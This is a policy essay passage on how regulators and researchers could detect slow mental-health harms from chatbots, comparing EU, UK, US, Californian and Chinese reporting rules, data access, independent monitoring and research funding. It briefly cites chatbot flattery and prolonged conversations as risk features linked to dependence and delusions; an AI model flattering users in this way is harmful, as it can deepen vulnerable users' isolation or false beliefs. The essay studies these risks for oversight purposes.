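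Most general chatbots aren't high-risk systems. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice, they have up to 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations for it. This duty comes closest to covering ChatGPT, but it too depends on someone linking the harm to the model.

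### The same chatbot, sold as treatment or as wellness

A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is usually a medical device, so much stricter rules apply. In the EU, the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must regularly estimate how many people use them. Device makers must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. This reporting rule suits slow harms because an increase can be clear even when the cause of each case is unclear.

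A maker can often avoid these rules by selling the same chatbot as a way to relax or feel less lonely. In the United States, the FDA generally doesn't apply its device requirements to low-risk products sold only for general wellness. In Britain, some mental health apps count as wellbeing or lifestyle products and may not have been through the same checks as devices, according to *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, from NCPS, a professional body for counsellors. The MHRA is Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices.

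This distinction makes some sense, because a patient who relies on a claimed treatment may forgo a better one. But it has little to do with how a chatbot might cause a slow harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to features such as flattery and prolonged conversations, whatever the product's category. The psychiatrist John Torous told the National Academy of Medicine's panel that one in three people have used a chatbot for some kind of emotional support. Under this distinction, a therapy app with 20,000 patients could face much stricter monitoring than a general chatbot with millions of users who talk to it about the same problems.

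Classifying a chatbot as a device doesn't guarantee good monitoring either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits incident reports to violations of fundamental rights and leaves reports of harm to health to the device rules.

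Britain may regulate general chatbots by another route, the Online Safety Act. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, welcomed a government announcement that AI chatbots will come under the Act. It mainly covers illegal content and content harmful to children, so it may do more about a chatbot that encourages self-harm than about one that gradually replaces a teenager's friends.

### Crisis referrals in California, user numbers in China

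California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts and how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

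If a company makes 10,000 referrals one year and 30,000 the next, it may have three times as many users, more users in crisis, or a better system for recognizing a crisis. Nobody can tell which without user numbers, and the law doesn't require companies to report them. It also requires no data on users who become dependent or isolated without ever mentioning suicide.

California could make the count more useful by asking companies to break down both users and referrals by how long people had used the product. A higher referral rate among long-term users would be a reason to investigate, though it might exist only because distressed people keep using the chatbot for longer. Companies could report these totals without identifying anyone.

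In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction. Companies would also have to carry out a safety assessment in certain cases, including when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment, which would go to the provincial regulator, would cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service.

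SB 243 leaves out those figures, and dependence is one of the main suspected slow harms. But the draft would also have companies continually judge their users' emotional states and share their findings with the authorities. A system that detects loneliness could be used to watch people for other reasons, and users who know about it may stop confiding in the chatbot. An assessment at one million users would also come early in a product's life, when a slow harm has barely begun to appear.

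The table compares four of these sets of rules with one another.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who has to link the harm to the product | User numbers | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines | A suspected reaction, or the date of a periodic review | Nobody, before reporting | Estimate goes to regulators | At least 10 years after authorization ends |
| EU medical devices | A serious incident or a rising trend | The company, at first | Estimate in periodic reviews for most devices | At least 10 years after the last sale (technical documents) |
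| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | The company | Not in incident reports | At least 10 years (documents) or 6 months (logs) |
| California's SB 243 | The end of each year | Nobody | Not required | No period set |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is a serious weakness for detecting slow harms. Six months of logs is enough to investigate what a system did before an accident. But if a harm takes five years to appear, a company could follow the rule and still have deleted the logs from the first four and a half years.

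### Can outside researchers demand the data?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then suggest another way to provide the data.

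Lawmakers designed the Act mainly for services that spread users' posts or search the web, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither category. ChatGPT's search function is a closer fit. OpenAI reported that the function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. However many users a service has, the strictest duties start only four months after the Commission formally designates it as very large. If a designation covered only search, researchers might get data on people's searches but not on the late-night conversations that worry psychiatrists.

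A designated service must also assess its own systemic risks at least once a year and pay for an independent audit. It only has to keep the documents behind each assessment for three years. If a harm takes five years to appear, the company may have discarded the records of what it suspected at the start before a researcher asks for them.

Even with full access to a chatbot's records, researchers couldn't tell from them who became ill. Access would be most useful to researchers who could also follow the same people through other sources, such as health records or a yearly survey. The Act gives researchers no right to health records, which they would have to get separately under privacy law.

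### Extending the Yellow Card scheme

Britain already has a public channel for spontaneous reports, the Yellow Card scheme. Anyone can use it to report a problem with a medicine, vaccine or medical device, including software and AI, according to the MHRA, which runs it. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in Digital Mental Health Technologies* gives chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example of what to report. The MHRA also announced in a newsletter that it had added AI therapy chatbots to the examples in its guidance for manufacturers. But the scheme's route for mental health apps is for regulated products, so there is no obvious way to report a delusion that grew out of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

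*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the scheme to cover mental health harms from AI in general. It points out that clinicians see patients but not how the chatbot works, while companies have the conversations but lack clinical expertise. Regulators can enforce rules but have no signal to act on. A shared channel could connect all three groups, so that companies use the reports to fix their models and regulators check that they have. The paper also calls for researchers and clinicians to agree on a standard definition of chatbot-associated psychosis, since people now use the popular term "AI psychosis" for everything from mania to heavy use.

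The Yellow Card scheme offers a precedent for adding a consumer product. It already accepts reports about e-cigarettes, which most people use without any medical purpose and whose worst effects may take decades to appear. EU law also requires e-cigarette makers to collect information on suspected health effects and submit annual sales figures. A similar duty for chatbot companies would provide the usage figures needed to calculate how often users report harm.

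The extension would probably work best for harms that people already suspect. Someone whose brother became convinced within weeks that a chatbot was conscious would have a reason to fill in the form, but someone who has gradually lost touch with friends would first have to recognize this as a harm and then connect it to the chatbot. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad studied both steps for the MHRA in *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, and considered whether building reporting into apps and app stores would help. A reporting button inside the app would still miss people who have stopped using it.

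The comparison group would also be a problem, because most of the scheme's other reports would be about medicines and vaccines. Loneliness would look extremely disproportionate for a chatbot because people rarely report it after a flu vaccine. The MHRA would need to invite reports about games and social media too, or use the chatbot reports only as individual cases for experts to read.

Even so, the proposal is worth adopting, though not as a substitute for following people over time. The scheme already exists, adding a category should cost little, and the first few reports of an unusual harm may be enough for clinicians to start asking their patients about it.

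### Independent monitors

Williams and Scurrell argue that it isn't enough for companies to evaluate themselves. Companies have a commercial reason to launch, and their testers are mostly adult technical professionals who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person would respond. Tests before release also end before a slow harm can begin. Williams and Scurrell therefore propose three layers of outside evaluation: automated simulations, attempts by experts to provoke failures, and monitoring after release.

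The measures would differ by age. For teenagers, a monitor might track how long they take to end a conversation and how much of their social contact is with AI. For people in their early twenties, it might test how well they perform tasks without help. People may lose out by handing over skills they are still learning, but Williams and Scurrell rightly treat this as a hypothesis to test, since there is little long-term evidence.

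Their focus on age also exposes a gap in laws that protect only minors. Someone who starts using an AI companion at 16 will be an adult within two years, well before a harm that takes five years to develop is likely to appear. Williams and Scurrell found no protections designed for people over 65, although four of the five sources of vulnerability in their scheme are high after that age.

They cite aviation, medicines and financial auditing as industries that already require outside checks. They acknowledge that medicines are the closest match, because regulators look for harms that appear only after years of use. Auditing is a less reassuring example because companies pay their own auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company.

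Companies can do some useful self-evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the most detailed published estimates of risky conversations, and no outsider could have done so without their data. An outside monitor could do more by checking that work than by repeating all of it. For example, the monitor could read random samples of the conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged and of those it didn't, then publish the error rates that OpenAI has left out. It could also keep a copy of the company's analysis plan, so that others could tell if the company left out an unwelcome result.

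The National Academy of Medicine's panelists doubted that the US government could write rules flexible enough to keep up with chatbots. They suggested that a new entity could develop shared protocols instead. But Torous said researchers still have no agreed list of the harms or ways to measure them, so a new entity would have to start there. It would also need a legal right to the data, because the company with the most to hide could decline to use a voluntary protocol.

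### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

Some researchers have started to organize without waiting for a regulator. The AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition launched in February 2026 with support from psychologists at the University of North Carolina and several campaign groups, according to Fairplay (2026), one of those groups. By October it had dropped "Harms" from its name. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of its first conference, held at the university on 19 and 20 October. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, reported that lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended alongside psychologists.

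SmarterArticles' blog post *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a meeting whose participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including dependence, learning, relationships and child development. They also plan shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review. This could help a lot with slow harms. If 20 teams all measured loneliness on the same scale from 2027, they could have a large pooled study by 2032, which would be impossible if each team used its own measure.

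One of the coalition's founders, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, has already surveyed more than 2,000 middle school students in one US state. More than half used chatbots, and roughly two to four students in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A single survey can't show whether chatbots caused that preference. If Prinstein could question the same students every year, researchers could check whether the preference came before or after heavy use.

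The coalition also collects anonymous accounts from people who noticed significant changes in behavior, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. Like the Human Line Project's accounts, these won't show how common such changes are without a count of how many people used AI this way. Only adults can fill in the form, so there will be no accounts directly from children, who are one of the coalition's main concerns.

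The coalition's ties to campaigners are a reason for some caution. A representative of the Future of Life Institute, one of the conference's partners, told the meeting that "we are in a public health emergency". Nobody has the data to establish that for slow harms. The coalition's literature review, as quoted by SmarterArticles, is an effort to "bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can bring in families and get results noticed, but a coalition that also supports policy groups may find it harder to publish a study showing no harm. It could guard against this by registering its studies in advance and committing to publish every result.

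### Privacy and secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to hand over everything. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and personal details such as the story of a divorce are harder to remove from a conversation than a name. Keeping conversations longer also exposes more of them to hackers and court orders. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted conversations as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users.

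Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for Google, accept in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, and that monitoring should ideally extend to people's health. But they present health monitoring as a long-term aim, because different organizations hold the data and the privacy, technical and organizational problems are hard. That aim needs a deadline, because these problems, though real, are also convenient for a company that would rather not know about harms.

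A company and a health service could solve much of the privacy problem by sharing less. The company would send a secure research center a coded identifier for each user, with monthly hours of use and the model version. The health service would send diagnoses under the same codes. Researchers would analyze the linked records inside the center and take away only tables of results. EU law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but allows longer storage for scientific research with suitable safeguards.

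Secure centers often block very small counts so that nobody can recognize a patient. This could hide the first sign of a rare slow harm, which may be only six cases. The center would need a way to alert a safety committee to numbers it wouldn't publish.

Morrin and colleagues consider consent essential for linking conversations to health records, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1% of a million users are in serious trouble, and 2% of them take part, compared with 10% of everyone else. The study would include 200 people in trouble and 99,000 others, so the measured rate would be about 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. For simple monthly totals, including people unless they opt out would give a much better estimate, though it would require more public trust.

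Commercial secrecy is a weaker argument. How a company trains its models may be valuable to a rival, but knowing how many people have used a chatbot for three years would do little to help a rival build one. Companies have a fairer complaint about publicity. OpenAI volunteered an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and a year later SmarterArticles was still using it for the headline "A Million Crisis Chats Weekly". Companies that publish nothing don't get such headlines. If every large company had to publish the same figures, none would suffer for being first, and readers could compare the figures.

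### Who pays for the research?

Researchers often depend on the companies for money as well as data. An OpenAI grant paid the participants in the two-week deactivation trial, and OpenAI employees helped run the four-week trial with MIT. The companies can fairly point out that few others were willing to pay for such work, and that both studies reported some unflattering results.

The greater risk is that some studies never get funded. A company that chooses whom to fund can favor researchers who want to study a product's benefits in a four-week trial over those who want to follow former users for five years. The evidence as a whole would then be lopsided even if every funded study were honest. A contract that guarantees the right to publish doesn't help, because it covers only the studies the company has chosen to fund.

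Drug regulation offers a partial solution, since companies pay fees that help fund the regulators but don't choose which officials review their products. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, with an independent panel awarding the grants. At one US cent per weekly user per year, ChatGPT alone would contribute about $12 million annually, enough to pay for several long-term studies. The panel would need members from outside both the industry and the campaign groups, and a term long enough to see a five-year study through.
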